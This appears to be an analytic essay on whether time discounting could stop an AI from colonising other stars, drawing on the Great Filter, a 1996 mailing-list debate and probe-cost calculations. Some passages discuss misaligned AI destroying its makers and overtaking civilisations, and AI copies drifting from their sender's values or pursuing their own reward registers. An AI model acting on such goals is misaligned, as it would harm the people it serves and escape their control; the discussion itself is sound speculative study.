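# Time discounting and the long wait for returns from interstellar expansion by AI

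## The proposal that impatience keeps an AI at home

Time discounting means giving a benefit less weight the later it arrives, as when a person takes $90 today over $100 next year. Interstellar travel involves much longer delays than ordinary economics does. A probe sent to another star would bring no return for at least decades, and perhaps for millions of years. In 1996 some members of an internet mailing list discussed whether a powerful artificial mind might keep its resources at home because of that wait. If most such minds did so, a galaxy could contain many of them and still look empty.

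### The empty sky and the Great Filter

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked where everybody was. The question has force because the galaxy is much older than the time it takes to cross it. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026) puts the galaxy's age at about 10 billion years and theDISK crossing time at about 10 million years for a craft travelling at 1% of the speed of light. A civilisation with a head start of just 1% of the galaxy's age would therefore have had time to cross it ten times. Energy does not seem to be a great obstacle either. A 10-kilogram probe at that speed carries about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, which a square kilometre of solar collector at the Earth's distance from the Sun gathers in a few hours. The first civilisation would not need to build a craft for every star, because self-replicating probes, which use local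 material to build industry and further probes where they arrive, could build most of them.

Nobody has found a trace of such a visit. The economist Robin Hanson (1998) argued in *The Great Filter* that a settled galaxy would be easy to notice. Settlers would take apart asteroids and perhaps planets for material, and the energy collectors they built around a star would change its light. But Jupiter is intact, and physics without life accounts well for the stars and galaxies astronomers see.

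Hanson listed nine steps from dead matter to a visible civilisation: a suitable star system, a molecule that reproduces, simple cells, complex cells, sex, many-celled life, tool-using animals with big brains, humanity's present state, and an explosion of colonies. Nothing we can see seems to have reached the last step, so at least one step must be very improbable. Hanson called the improbable step or steps the Great Filter, and guessed that most of it lies in early biology. Hanson thought it was weak to explain the empty sky by choice, with civilisations growing wise or contemplative and losing interest in expansion. A few exceptions would be enough to fill the sky with colonies, so such an explanation has to hold almost without exception, and the writers who proposed them gave no reason to expect that.

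### Why a hostile AI does not explain the silence

Artificial intelligence at first seems a good candidate for the filter. *Is artificial intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (Garrett, 2024) proposes that AI overtakes civilisations before they have a stable presence on more than one planet, so that a typical civilisation lasts less than 200 years.

A misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its makers intended, might destroy its makers and then gather matter and energy from one star after another, much as they would have done. *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, a post on the forum LessWrong ("UFAI" is short for unfriendly AI), builds on Hanson's parenthetical remark that this sort of disaster "should be visible". The AI would itself be expanding, lasting life, which nobody has seen. The post also infers that the more confident someone is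 that the filter lies ahead of humanity, the less they should think an expanding AI is the main danger, and vice versa.

In response to the post, one reader suggested that an AI spreading at almost the speed of light would arrive so soon after its own light that no one would see it coming. Another replied that if such AIs were common, they would have taken most of the available worlds early, and few young civilisations would appear as late as humanity has. A third suggested that an AI without the goal of gathering resources quickly beyond its own solar system would leave no evidence for anyone to find.

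Ivliev reports a 2026 argument by Sergey Popov that if a civilisation wanted to expand mainly for prestige and romance, it would lose interest once it handed its large decisions to rational AI. Ivliev rejects this as a general rule because probes also serve as insurance against disaster, scientific instruments and archives. This reply does not appear to rule out impatience as a reason to stay home, since an AI can agree that a colony would be useful and still hold that the benefits would come far too late.

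### What discounting is

In the simplest model, an agent multiplies the value of a benefit t years away by e^(−ρt), where ρ, the discount rate, is the yearly rate at which this factor falls. At a rate of 3% a year, a benefit of 100 units due in 50 years is worth about 22 units now, because e^(−0.03 × 50) = e^(−1.5) ≈ 0.223. Another 50 years of delay multiplies the value by 0.223 again, reducing it to about 5 units.

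Greaves (2017), in *Discounting for Public Policy*, defines this multiplier, the discount factor, as the largest sacrifice today that is worth making for one extra unit at the later date. An agent's discount function gives the discount factor for every delay. A constant discount rate produces the exponential function in the example, but in other discount functions the rate falls as the delay grows.

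The word "discounting" covers several motives. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, use it for any reason to care less about a future consequence, and complain that the standard economic model, which Paul Samuelson proposed in 1937, squeezes all of those reasons into a single number. For a probe, three of them matter:

- Pure time preference is caring less about a benefit only because it comes later.
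- Risk lowers the value of a late benefit because the probe may fail, or its owner may be gone, before anything comes back.
- Forgone returns are what the same resources would have produced at home in the meantime.

Risk, pure time preference and forgone returns could each produce a discount rate of 3%, but each depends on different facts. A more reliable probe, for example, reduces the discount for risk without changing pure time preference. The distinction matters for the 1996 exchange because the original argument was mostly about forgone returns, and the first reply treated it as one about preferences.

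### The exchange of September 1996

The Extropians were a group enthusiastic about life extension, machine intelligence and space exploration. According to *The Extropian Creed*, the magazine that brought them together first appeared in 1988, and their e-mail list started in 1991. In August 1996, Hanson posted an early version of the Great Filter essay to the list. A few weeks later, in a thread about how greedy superhuman minds would be, one member wrote that an insatiable intelligence should already have converted every star system.

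*Re: Darwinian Extropy* (Clemmensen, 1996) may be the first statement of the idea that an AI greedy for resources could still stay in one system because of impatience. Dan Clemmensen imagined a superintelligence, a mind far beyond any human's, that wants as much computing speed and capacity as it can get. It can use a given lump of matter to enlarge its computer at home, or put it into a mission that brings back more capacity later. Such a mind thinks so fast that the return lies "an incredibly large number of computational cycles into the future", and Clemmensen felt that it might well keep the matter at home. It might even turn itself into a neutron star, since a smaller body has shorter signal delays, and the wait would then be even longer by its own clock.

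Hanson replied the next day, restating the argument as an economic claim that discount rates might make colonisation not worthwhile. Hanson doubted that a mind the size of a solar system would have one set of values, and thought some of its parts would surely want to explore. Hanson added that competition between the parts would shape their discount rates. Anders Sandberg gave a physical reason to expect many parts, arguing that signals take so long to cross a solar system that the components of such a mind would need a good deal of autonomy. Sandberg (1996) saw no reason why these subminds would not set out on their own.

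In reply, Clemmensen made explicit the assumption that each star system would have one superintelligence, which would analyse its next move exhaustively once it had put everything at home to use. All of these minds might then reach the same "super-logical conclusion" that star travel is not worthwhile. If so, the Great Filter argument would be flawed, because it relies on many different agents existing, at least some of whom would make themselves known. On the point about inner disagreement, Clemmensen replied that a superintelligence would probably have conscious control of its own architecture, so a model of the human mind as a committee might not apply to it.

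Hanson then pointed out that whether a project is economical depends on the preferences of whoever decides. He asked what process would make all these minds converge on a preference that gives almost no weight to long-run returns. Without such a process, he wrote, we should expect motives to vary across the visible universe, so the scenario would be possible but not plausible.

Clemmensen proposed speed of thought as the process. Hanson did not see why hardware should fix a discount rate, and that seems right as far as it goes. A fast mind may experience a century as a much longer time, but its speed does not determine how much it cares about what happens at the end. Clemmensen then argued that sending a probe means forgoing returns at home, since a probe can send back only matter or information, and the superintelligence could use the probe's mass to compute the information long before any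 report arrived. This is the weakest argument in the exchange because, as Hanson pointed out, nobody can compute an answer without the right inputs, and thinking at home cannot establish what a particular distant planet is made of. Hanson added that a proof of some universal minimum discount rate for computers would be well worth publishing, but that Clemmensen was a long way from having one.

### How fast the value of extra capital must fall

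Late in the month, the philosopher Nick Bostrom joined the discussion with *Re: Darwinian extropy* (Bostrom, 1996). He gave little weight to Hanson's point about information, since a superintelligence need not be curious about the details of remote places. He thought it a bigger problem that a superintelligence might be biased towards the near future, as people are, or might stay at home even without that bias, because capital (mass or energy) tied up in a mission cannot compute in the meantime. Whether an unbiased superintelligence would stay at home depends on a function f, which gives its power to do valuable computing for each amount of capital it holds.

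If f is a straight line, the mission is easily the better choice, because the mind gives up the output of one small probe during the wait and gains far more capital afterwards. Bostrom put the wait at perhaps a thousand years and the period of enjoyment at perhaps billions. With a thousand-year wait, a billion years of enjoyment and no bias towards the near future, staying at home is better only if the yearly loss from giving up the probe is more than a million times the yearly gain from the mission.

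The function f might instead have a kink, a level past which more capital hardly helps. Bostrom thought the argument would still fail. Minds that began below the kink would send out probes to reach it. Because returns come a planet or a solar system at a time, most minds would overshoot the kink and then have little to lose by spending the spare capital on more probes. The argument works only if f is a curve on which, at every level, a slight loss hurts badly and a slight gain barely helps. Bostrom called this an inverted exponential and said that its constants would have to be "rather great".

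Suppose, for example, that a mind's computing power is f = F(1 − e^(−C/c)), where C is the capital it holds, F is the ceiling on its computing power, and each additional amount c closes about 63% of the remaining gap to the ceiling. By sending away a mass m, the mind loses F·e^(−C/c)·(e^(m/c) − 1) of computation a year. The largest possible return, however many solar systems it includes, adds no more than F·e^(−C/c) a year. For the loss to be a million times that gain, e^(m/c) must be about a million, so m must be roughly 14 times c. With a 10-kilogram probe, c is about 700 grams. Such a mind would get nearly all the computing power it could ever have from its first 10 kilograms of matter, and it is hard to see why it would use up a whole solar system, as Clemmensen's does.

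Bostrom also noted that if valuable computations can run in parallel to a considerable degree, the value of extra capital falls far too slowly for the argument to work. Leitl (1996), another member of the list, objected more bluntly that a system-wide mind would not feel the loss of one probe's mass. Forgone returns alone therefore do not seem enough to show that an AI would stay at home, and the argument also needs a strong preference for the near future.

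In reply to Bostrom, Clemmensen denied actually believing that superintelligences would behave this way, and called their motives incomprehensible to humans. The discount rate was "intended only as an example" of the broader possibility that something about being a superintelligence makes all of them choose not to explore.

### The argument in premises

Clemmensen never set out the argument in one place, so it has to be assembled from the messages. Its conclusion is that superintelligences use up their home systems and go no further. It needs six premises, the fifth of which is unstated.

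1. One superintelligence controls each star system. If rivals exist, or parts of the mind can act alone, some may have longer horizons, and the premise then depends on whether patient agents displace impatient ones.
2. Matter kept at home is useful at once, while matter sent to another star yields nothing until the payoff lag is over, that is, the time for travel, construction and any return trip. This is plainly true. How much it matters depends on how steep a discount rate makes a single probe not worth sending.
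3. The mind does discount that steeply. Fast thinking was Clemmensen's explanation, and it is only one candidate for where a steep rate could come from.
4. No return is large enough to make up for the delay. A colony can found further colonies, so it is not enough to look at one probe and one star; the test is whether discounting stops a whole wave of expansion.
5. The discounting lasts. Clemmensen also held that a superintelligence would understand and reprogram itself, which sits awkwardly with this premise and raises the question of whether an AI would edit its own discounting away.
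6. Nearly every superintelligence meets the first five conditions. Hanson reminded Bostrom that each step of the filter has a size, so the matter to settle is how much of the empty sky discounting can explain. Even a mind that never leaves home might give itself away, if it surrounds its star with enough machinery to change the light.

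## How steep a discount rate makes a single probe not worth sending

Clemmensen compares using matter at home now with using far more of it later. The result depends on the resources a probe requires, its annual yield once working, and the length of the payoff lag. Physics limits all three, even for an AI whose motives nobody can guess, so we can estimate the break-even rate, which is the discount rate at which the project's returns are worth exactly as much as the resources put into it.

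### The cost of a launch

The most detailed estimates of launch energy come from *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), which describes probes designed to reach other galaxies. The same probes could stop at a nearby star. Each probe consists of a replicator, the self-copying machine that has to arrive, plus the rocket and fuel that slow it down. A magnetic gun or a laser at home accelerates the probe, and Armstrong and Sandberg assume that this launcher converts at least half of its energy into the probe's motion.

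The replicator's mass is the hardest figure to estimate. Armstrong and Sandberg take 500 tonnes as an upper bound, based on a 1980 design for a fusion-powered replicator that needs 500 years to copy itself. Their working figure is 30 grams. Biology supports a mass this small, because an acorn can weigh a gram and it builds a large solar-powered structure that makes more acorns. Software and blueprints would add little mass, since DNA holds close to 10^21 bits per gram.

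Nearly all of the launch mass is braking fuel, because the fuel a rocket needs grows exponentially with the speed it has to lose. For a 30-gram replicator, Armstrong and Sandberg get these figures:

| Braking rocket | Speed (share of light speed) | Launch mass | Energy of motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 4.87 × 10^20 J |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 8.99 × 10^20 J |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 2.74 × 10^18 J |

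The Sun emits 3.8 × 10^26 joules every second. Allowing for launch losses, the fission probe needs less energy than the Sun emits in three microseconds. The same design scaled up to carry a 500-tonne replicator needs about 43 seconds of the Sun's output.

Armstrong and Sandberg name rocket efficiency as one of the weakest parts of the plan, and later work supports the worry. Their fission rocket has an exhaust speed of about 4% of light speed, but the fission design described by Bailer-Jones (2026), in *The Physics of Interstellar Travel*, reaches only 1.7%. At that exhaust speed, a probe braking from half the speed of light would need a launch mass about 10^14 times the replicator's, instead of about a million times. Braking from a tenth of light speed would need a launch mass about 370 times the replicator's at the same exhaust speed, and about 21 times with the exhaust planned for Daedalus,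 a fusion rocket that the British Interplanetary Society studied in the 1970s.

Lasers are also less efficient at moderate speeds than the assumed 50%. Bailer-Jones calculates that pushing a ten-gram sail to 8.5% of light speed takes about 11 gigawatt-hours, roughly twelve times the sail's final kinetic energy. A light sail also cannot stop, so it can observe a planet for a few hours but cannot build anything there.

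The 30-gram replicator has critics too. Centauri Dreams' *What the Comments Taught Me* (2026) addresses the closure problem, which is whether a machine can make all of its own parts, and rejects living things as evidence that it is easy to solve. Unlike a machine that makes computer chips, a cell needs no vacuum, pure silicon or bearings accurate to a micron, and it can tolerate a great deal of error and the loss of most of its offspring. A replicator of several hundred kilograms therefore seems a safer assumption than a 30-gram one, though nobody has built a replicator of any size.

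### The length of the wait

The nearest star, Proxima Centauri, is 4.25 light years away. Bailer-Jones notes that a craft must travel at 8.5% of light speed, about 1,500 times as fast as Voyager 1, to reach it in 50 years. A fission rocket might take about a thousand years under optimistic assumptions. The trip would take about 75,000 years at Voyager 1's speed.

In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, construction then starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury, which power the mining of the planet for material to build more collectors. Each batch of material takes five years to process and place in orbit, and more collectors make the mining faster. On these assumptions, dismantling Mercury takes 31 years, with most of the material removed in the last four.

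The end of that schedule looks too fast because of heat. Lifting the planet's mass in four years takes about 10^22 watts, and the paper assumes that processing and losses take nine times as much power again. A body of Mercury's size, even at the boiling point of iron, radiates only about 4 × 10^20 watts. At that limit, ten years of work would remove about half a percent of the planet. But each year, half a percent of a full set of collectors would still gather trillions of times the energy needed to launch a small probe, so the first useful returns do not have to wait until the whole planet is dismantled.

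*Space Exploration Through Self-Replication Technology Compensates for Discounting* (Ellery, 2017) proposes a faster schedule, using self-copying factories on the Moon. Each machine builds two more every six months, so the population triples twice a year and reaches about a million in six years. If one-tonne machines kept up that pace, their total mass would be half that of Mercury after 42 generations, or 21 years.

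The last part of the lag depends on what has to come back. A report from Proxima takes 4.25 years to arrive. Bailer-Jones cites designs for small craft that send between 266 bits and 390 megabits a second, the higher rate requiring a receiver equivalent to a telescope 10 kilometres wide. A colony with a star's power could build far larger transmitters. Cargo needs a second voyage to bring it back. Nothing has to come back if the AI cares about what happens at the destination, because it wants as many of some object as possible to exist anywhere.

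These waits are measured on the sender's clock. At 99% of light speed, a probe would age about seven months on the way to Proxima while its sender waited 4.3 years. In a paper written in 1978, the economist Krugman (2010) examined how to charge interest on goods in transit when observers disagree about the transit time. According to Gizmodo's summary, he concluded that interest should be calculated using clocks on the ground rather than on the ship.

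For a capable AI sending a probe to the nearest star, a reasonable figure for the lag is 60 years, made up of 50 years of flight, about six of building and four for the signal. Waiting for a complete set of collectors would add two or three decades.

### Shulman's estimate

In 2018 the researcher Carl Shulman asked whether a colonisation probe would be worth sending at ordinary interest rates. He first compared the energy a mission needs with the energy it could collect. Sunlight delivers 5.5 × 10^24 joules to the Earth's surface each year, about a million times the energy a mission needs. The Sun's whole output is 1.2 × 10^34 joules a year, so a swarm of collectors around a similar star would capture almost ten orders of magnitude more. Collecting for the billions of years that the star shines would add another nine or ten. Altogether, the probe could harvest at least 10^25 times the energy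 used for its trip.

The implied cost is about 5.5 × 10^18 joules, which is close to what Armstrong and Sandberg's antimatter probe needs after launch losses.

Against these gains Shulman set a table of discount factors:

| Delay (years) | 0.1% a year | 3% a year | 7% a year | 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.990 | 0.737 | 0.484 | 0.349 |
| 50 | 0.951 | 0.218 | 0.0266 | 0.00515 |
| 100 | 0.905 | 0.0476 | 7.05 × 10^−4 | 2.66 × 10^−5 |
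| 230 | 0.794 | 9.07 × 10^−4 | 5.64 × 10^−8 | 2.99 × 10^−11 |
| 500 | 0.606 | 2.43 × 10^−7 | 1.74 × 10^−16 | 1.32 × 10^−23 |
| 1,000 | 0.368 | 5.91 × 10^−14 | 3.04 × 10^−32 | 1.75 × 10^−46 |
| 5,000 | 0.00672 | 7.22 × 10^−67 | 2.60 × 10^−158 | 1.63 × 10^−229 |

Many of these weights are tiny, but the returns are enormous. After a thousand years at 3%, a benefit keeps about 6 × 10^−14 of its value. A star that yields 10^15 times the launch cost each year would still repay that cost almost sixty times over in its first year of output. Shulman concluded that a mission at 10% of light speed would comfortably cover its energy costs at current market rates. At 1% of light speed or less, it would need a low discount rate or fast construction.

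The billions of years of starlight barely affect the result of this calculation. To an agent that discounts at 3% a year, an endless stream of output is worth only about 33 years of that output on the day it begins. The 10^25 figure is therefore relevant to a very patient agent, while an impatient one should use the yearly ratio of about 10^15.

The estimate assumes that the sender can collect the returns. Shulman expected these to be mostly information that takes a lot of computing to produce but little energy to send, such as research results, blueprints and entertainment. The colony could also send back matter. Fast cargo might deliver from half to a thousandth of the energy spent on sending it, or less, while slow cargo, at 0.1% of light speed or below, would waste much less. Whether it sends information or matter, the colony has to honour the sender's claim, which Shulman thought might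 require an extraordinarily stable AI.

### The break-even rate

Suppose that a probe costs C at launch, yields nothing for T years, and then yields F every year. With a constant discount rate ρ, a return in year t has weight e^(−ρt). Adding up all the returns from year T onwards gives

value = F·e^(−ρT)/ρ.

The division by ρ turns an endless yearly income into a single sum at the date when it starts, and e^(−ρT) discounts that sum back to the launch. At the break-even rate the value equals C, so

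ρT + ln ρ = ln(F/C).

An AI should send the probe if its discount rate is lower than this, but not if it is higher. This assumes the AI would otherwise leave the energy idle. If it could make the energy grow at home, ρ would also include that growth rate.

If cost and return are both measured in energy, Shulman's inputs give an F/C of about 2 × 10^15 per year, or roughly 10^15. Reaching that ratio doesn't require anything as exotic as antimatter. With a 50% efficient launcher and a Daedalus-type exhaust for braking, the same ratio allows a replicator of about 600 kilograms to travel at a tenth of light speed and brake at its destination.

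The rates below are calculated from these published inputs; neither Shulman nor Armstrong and Sandberg give them. The second and third columns of rates apply if the project's reward is a million or a trillion times smaller relative to its cost.

| Payoff lag (years) | What might take that long | F/C = 10^15 | F/C = 10^9 | F/C = 10^3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Proxima at 8.5% of light speed | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
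| 1,000 | Proxima by fission rocket | 0.038 | 0.024 | 0.011 |
| 10,000 | A star 100 light years away at 1% of light speed | 0.0040 | 0.0027 | 0.0014 |
| 100,000 | Proxima at slightly less than Voyager's speed | 4.2 × 10^−4 | 2.9 × 10^−4 | 1.6 × 10^−4 |
| 1,000,000 | A star 10,000 light years away at 1% of light speed | 4.5 × 10^−5 | 3.1 × 10^−5 | 1.8 × 10^−5 |

A rate of 0.58 is extreme by human standards, since an agent with that rate halves the weight of a benefit for every 14 months of delay. Ordinary impatience is therefore far too weak to stop an AI from sending a probe on a quick trip to the nearest star. For a lag of a thousand years, the threshold falls to about 3.8% a year, which is within the range of ordinary interest rates. For a lag of a million years, even an agent that discounts at 0.01% a year is too impatient to send the probe.

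The columns differ far less than the rows because cost and yield enter the condition through a logarithm, while the wait multiplies ρ directly. At discount rates near the threshold for a 60-year wait, each additional year removes 44% of the value, so a tenfold rise in cost has the same effect as waiting four more years. Making the probe a million times as expensive lowers the threshold from 0.58 to 0.36, whereas making the wait ten times as long would lower it almost tenfold.

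This is why a cost that would settle a human government's decision may hardly affect an AI's. *An interstellar mission to the closest black hole?* (2025) estimates that the lasers for a launch at a third of light speed would cost about a trillion euros today, and something like a billion in 20 to 30 years if prices keep falling at their recent pace. Cutting a project's whole cost a thousandfold would raise a 60-year break-even rate only from 0.47 to 0.58.

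Impatience is also a reason to pay for a faster probe. At speeds well below that of light, doubling the speed takes four times the energy. If the thousand-year trip became a 500-year trip at four times the cost, its break-even rate would rise from 0.038 to 0.072. A lighter craft also helps. *Science from the In Situ Exploration of the Proxima Centauri System* (2026) reports that the speed a given laser can provide is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the craft's mass, so cutting the mass to a sixteenth doubles the speed. The gain from speed is limited for rockets, because the fuel needed for braking grows exponentially with speed and remains a large term even after taking its logarithm. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, found that groups hoping to reach distant destinations quickly do well to expand nearby at a lower speed first and gather resources there.

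Slow construction can lower the break-even discount rate more than a slow ship can. The 500-tonne replicator, sent to Proxima at a tenth of light speed, would still have a very good F/C ratio of about 10^12. But if it and each of its copies take 500 years to make another, turning a mass half that of Mercury into machinery takes 58 doublings, or 29,000 years, and the break-even rate falls to roughly 0.1% a year. With a total lag of 60 years, the same machine would have a break-even rate of 47% a year. So the strongest engineering objection to Shulman's result is that replicators might be slow, which matters much more than their being heavy.

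### Why studies of human projects reach the opposite answer

In *Organizing and financing interstellar space projects*, Ceyssens, Driesen and colleagues (2011) found that private investment in star travel is unlikely even at very low interest rates. They calculated that at 1% a year over a thousand years, profits would have to be 20,959 times the original investment to break even.

The arithmetic is correct and fits the condition above. At that rate and lag, a project with a permanent income breaks even when it yields about 208 times its cost every year. A trillion-dollar probe that sends back pictures could not earn that much, but the expected yield of a self-replicating probe that takes over a star is more than a trillion times higher than this threshold. Ceyssens and colleagues also assume that the economy stops growing and that a colony can send back only signals for centuries. These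 assumptions make the return so poor that even a low discount rate keeps investors out.

Hosek (2007) argues in *Economics and the Fermi Paradox* that sensible decisions about resources lead every planet-bound civilisation to give up on star travel. That argument would cover an AI with self-copying industry only if the wait for returns were very long, the AI's discount rate very steep, or the returns nearly worthless to it.

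Ellery makes the opposite mistake by claiming that self-replication defeats discounting altogether because output grows faster than discounting reduces its value. This argument holds on the Moon, where growth can start within a few years. At another star, growth starts only after the flight and ends when the local matter or starlight runs out. Replication raises F and shortens construction, but it does not shorten the flight.

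### What could break the result

F/C should compare the value of the energy returned and spent, not just the amounts, because a joule at Proxima may not be worth as much as a joule at home. An AI that already has one star may care little about a second. At a discount rate of 3% a year and a 60-year lag, the probe is worth sending if its yearly return is worth at least 18% as much as the energy spent on it. If the physical ratio is 10^15, the probe would be worth sending even if the AI found all but about one part in 5 × 10^15 of the star's output useless.

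That leaves the sort of mind Bostrom described in 1996, which gets almost everything it wants from its first few kilograms of matter, or one with a goal it can complete at home. If a distant star is worth exactly nothing to such a mind, it won't send a probe at any discount rate, even zero, so discounting doesn't explain why it stays at home.

The form of the return affects the break-even discount rate mainly by changing the delay. If the AI brings energy or material home from Proxima at 8.5% of light speed, the delay is about 110 years, and the break-even rate is still 26% a year even when only a thousandth of the return is usable. Cargo sent at 0.1% of light speed loses much less on the way but takes more than 4,000 years, which lowers the break-even rate to about 0.9% a year. An AI that wants things to exist at the destination can skip the return journey, which raises the rate slightly,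 from 58% to 63% a year.

Some motives for sending a probe do not involve income. Armstrong and Sandberg list escaping a dominant group, protecting against disaster at home and arriving before a rival. Discounting applies to these too, but only over the time until the probe serves its purpose. A probe sent as protection against disaster may do so soon after it lands.

Lost probes are a small problem. Armstrong and Sandberg would send two probes to each target at their lower speeds and 40 at 99% of light speed, to allow for dust between galaxies. Dust inside a galaxy is much denser. Bailer-Jones cites simulations in which about a centimetre of graphite or quartz protects a craft at 5 to 10% of light speed from all but the largest grains, and recommends sending a swarm because no shield stops the largest. Sending 40 probes instead of one lowers the 60-year threshold from 0.58 to 0.52. If only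 one probe in a million got through, the threshold would still be 0.36.

A risk that continues year after year is different because it compounds. A probe with a 1% chance of failing each year has a better than even chance of surviving 60 years, but its chance of surviving a million years is about e^(−10,000). No swarm is large enough to make up for that. A yearly risk acts like an increase in the discount rate, so the rates in the table are limits on impatience and yearly risk combined.

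The colony might also keep everything for itself. Shulman noted that if colonists treat their sponsor as just another trading partner, much of the benefit goes to everyone and nobody has a strong reason to pay for the launch. Losing most of the return hardly matters, since a colony that sends home a millionth of its output still supports a threshold of 0.36. But if the colony sends home nothing, the probe isn't worth launching unless the AI values what the colony does anyway.

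An AI has an advantage over a human sponsor because it can put a copy of itself in charge. But copying is imperfect, and *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (2016) argues that errors would accumulate as probes reproduce. This is a danger even within a single star system, since the fast construction schedule needs 42 generations of machines. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (Ellery, 2025) proposes error-correcting codes and a cap on the number of generations. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that sending probes directly to their targets leaves very few steps between the original and any colony, so values have little chance to drift.

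A perfect copy of an AI may still be the wrong agent to send. If the AI wants a high score in its own reward register, the copy will care about the copy's register instead, and the original has no reason to expect a share of what the copy gains. This problem doesn't arise if the AI wants a certain kind of object to exist, because the copy will want the same thing and work for it.

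## Whether discounting stops a whole wave of expansion

A probe that reaches Proxima can build more probes, so the break-even discount rate for a single launch does not determine how much of the galaxy an AI would settle. Each further ring of stars yields returns later than the one before, so an AI might settle a few neighbouring stars and then find the returns from the rest too distant in time to justify continuing. According to a 2011 calculation, an agent with ordinary discount rates has no reason to expand at all.

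### Growth as a power of time

In the LessWrong post *Rationalists don't care about the future*, PhilGoetz (2011) makes assumptions that favour expansion. A civilisation starts at the centre of the galaxy, where the stars are densest, spreads at the speed of light and makes perfect use of each star from the moment it arrives. The post treats the galaxy as a flat disc 100,000 light years across, with 100 billion stars that thin out evenly towards the edge. After t years the civilisation holds about 120t² − 0.0016t³ stars, and its utility in that year is proportional to that number. The post drops the second term because it only reduces the number of stars.

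The discount rate comes from investment returns, which the post takes to double an investor's money about every ten years. Value then halves with every ten years of delay, so ρ = (ln 2)/10 ≈ 0.0693 a year. Seen from the start, the whole expansion is worth

∫ 120t²·e^(−ρt) dt, from t = 0 to infinity.

Between year 10 and year 20 the number of stars quadruples while the discount factor halves, so the discounted yearly value rises. Between year 100 and year 110 the number of stars grows by only 21% while the discount factor halves again, so the discounted yearly value falls. It peaks around year 29 and declines from then on. A higher power of time, as in a space with more dimensions, would only move the peak. A reader called Manfred gave the general argument that a speed limit and a maximum utility per unit of space mean that utility can only grow polynomially, and exponential discounting always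 overtakes polynomial growth.

Only exponential growth could keep up with exponential discounting. Carl Shulman suggested that a loophole in physics might allow it, and PhilGoetz added that new knowledge might raise the utility of each star exponentially forever. Neither seems likely, and this part of the argument is sound.

### The reversed figure

The post then reports how much of the value comes early, and here it has the numbers the wrong way round. Leaving out the constant 120, the value that arrives after year T is

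∫ t²·e^(−ρt) dt, from T to infinity = e^(−ρT)·(T²/ρ + 2T/ρ² + 2/ρ³).

With T = 0 this gives the total value, 2/ρ³ ≈ 6,006. With T = 10 it gives the value of everything after the first ten years, about 5,805. The first ten years account for the remaining 200 or so, which is 3.3% of the total. *Rationalists don't care about the future* reverses the two periods, giving 5,805 as the value of the first ten years and 3.3% as the share of everything later.

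Dreaded_Anomaly, a reader who had already found another mistake in the integral, pointed this out in the comments. With the 120 restored, the first ten years are worth about 24,008 out of 720,667. PhilGoetz replied that if value halves every ten years, half of the total should arrive within ten years, and he did not change the post. That check works for a constant income, but this income starts at zero and grows.

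With the correct figures, about 94% of the value falls between year 10 and year 100, and about 3% comes later. Everything after the first thousand years still makes up only about 2 × 10^−27 of the total. But an agent with this discount rate cares a good deal about the stars it could reach within a century.

The post also considers minds for which subjective time runs 100 times as fast, so that value halves every 0.1 years and ρ is 6.93 a year. It correctly puts all but 1.95 × 10^−27 of the value in the first ten years, the same fraction as for a thousand years at the slower rate, because ρT is the same. The result depends on the mind discounting by the time it experiences. Shulman noted the odd consequence that such a mind could put itself into storage and feel no time pass while automatic probes did the work. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), a paper on civilisations that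 might sleep until the universe is colder, similarly suggests that a hibernating civilisation might discount only the waiting it experiences.

### A small share of the total can still be worth buying

PhilGoetz concluded from these sums that a discounting agent "need not even consider expansion beyond our planet". This confuses the share of all future value that lies in the distant future with whether one more probe returns more than it costs. An AI has to decide whether the probe is worth its cost before launching it.

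In the post's model, a civilisation that never leaves its first star gets one star's worth of utility a year. At a discount rate of ρ = 0.0693, that is worth 1/ρ, or about 14 star-years, in total, while expansion is worth about 720,000. Stars near the Sun are much sparser than in the model, at roughly 0.0023 per cubic light year, but spreading through them at the speed of light would still be worth about 2,500 star-years. An agent that wants stars and discounts at this rate should therefore clearly expand.

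A reader, CuSithBell, came close to this objection by asking whether an agent with the same values would end up with more utility if it expanded anyway. The reply was that expansion means giving up something else, and CuSithBell answered that this contradicted the post's assumption that utility simply rises with the number of stars. There is a trade-off, but the post never quantifies it. At Shulman's ratio of yearly return to launch cost, about 10^15, a probe to Proxima with a 60-year lag is worth about 2 × 10^14 times its cost to an agent that halves the value of returns for every ten years of delay.

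The mind that runs 100 times faster, however, should stay at home, because its discount rate of 6.93 a year is about twelve times the break-even rate of 0.58 for that trip. Its steep discounting over the first 60 years is enough to rule out the trip. Most of the post compares polynomial growth with exponential decay, but that comparison doesn't affect this decision.

The break-even rates for million-year lags show that discounting rules out a single mission to the far side of the galaxy. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* similarly suggests that high discount rates may prevent long-range projects such as interstellar travel, which would leave only patient civilisations acting on the largest scales. But nobody has to plan or fund the crossing of a galaxy as one project.

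### Expansion by hops

Suppose an AI sends a copy of itself to a nearby star because the return, even after discounting, is worth more than the resources the launch uses. Once the copy has built its industry, it has a star's output at its disposal and unsettled stars nearby. It faces the same decision as its founder, since another launch would use about the same resources and bring about the same return after about the same wait. If the first launch was worth making, so is the next one, and the same holds for the copy at the third star. Expansion can therefore continue to the far side of the galaxy even if the founder gives no weight to what happens there, because later copies decide on the later launches.

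Shulman's post, *financial returns of interstellar* (2018), notes that a colony could use its new energy to send out further probes "at no direct cost to the Solar System". Shulman counted the stars those probes reached as a bonus for a patient investor. The argument that impatient colonies would keep expanding without any patient investor does not seem to have a published source.

Let H be the value of a star to an agent that has just begun to use it and will never launch anything. Let V be the value of the same star when the agent can also send one probe to a fresh star, at cost C and with payoff lag T. The agent at the next star will have the same option, so

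V = H + max(0, e^(−ρT)·V − C).

The option can't lower a star's value, so V is at least H, and a launch is worthwhile whenever e^(−ρT)·H is greater than C. If a star yields F a year, H is F/ρ, and this condition is the same as the break-even condition for a single probe.

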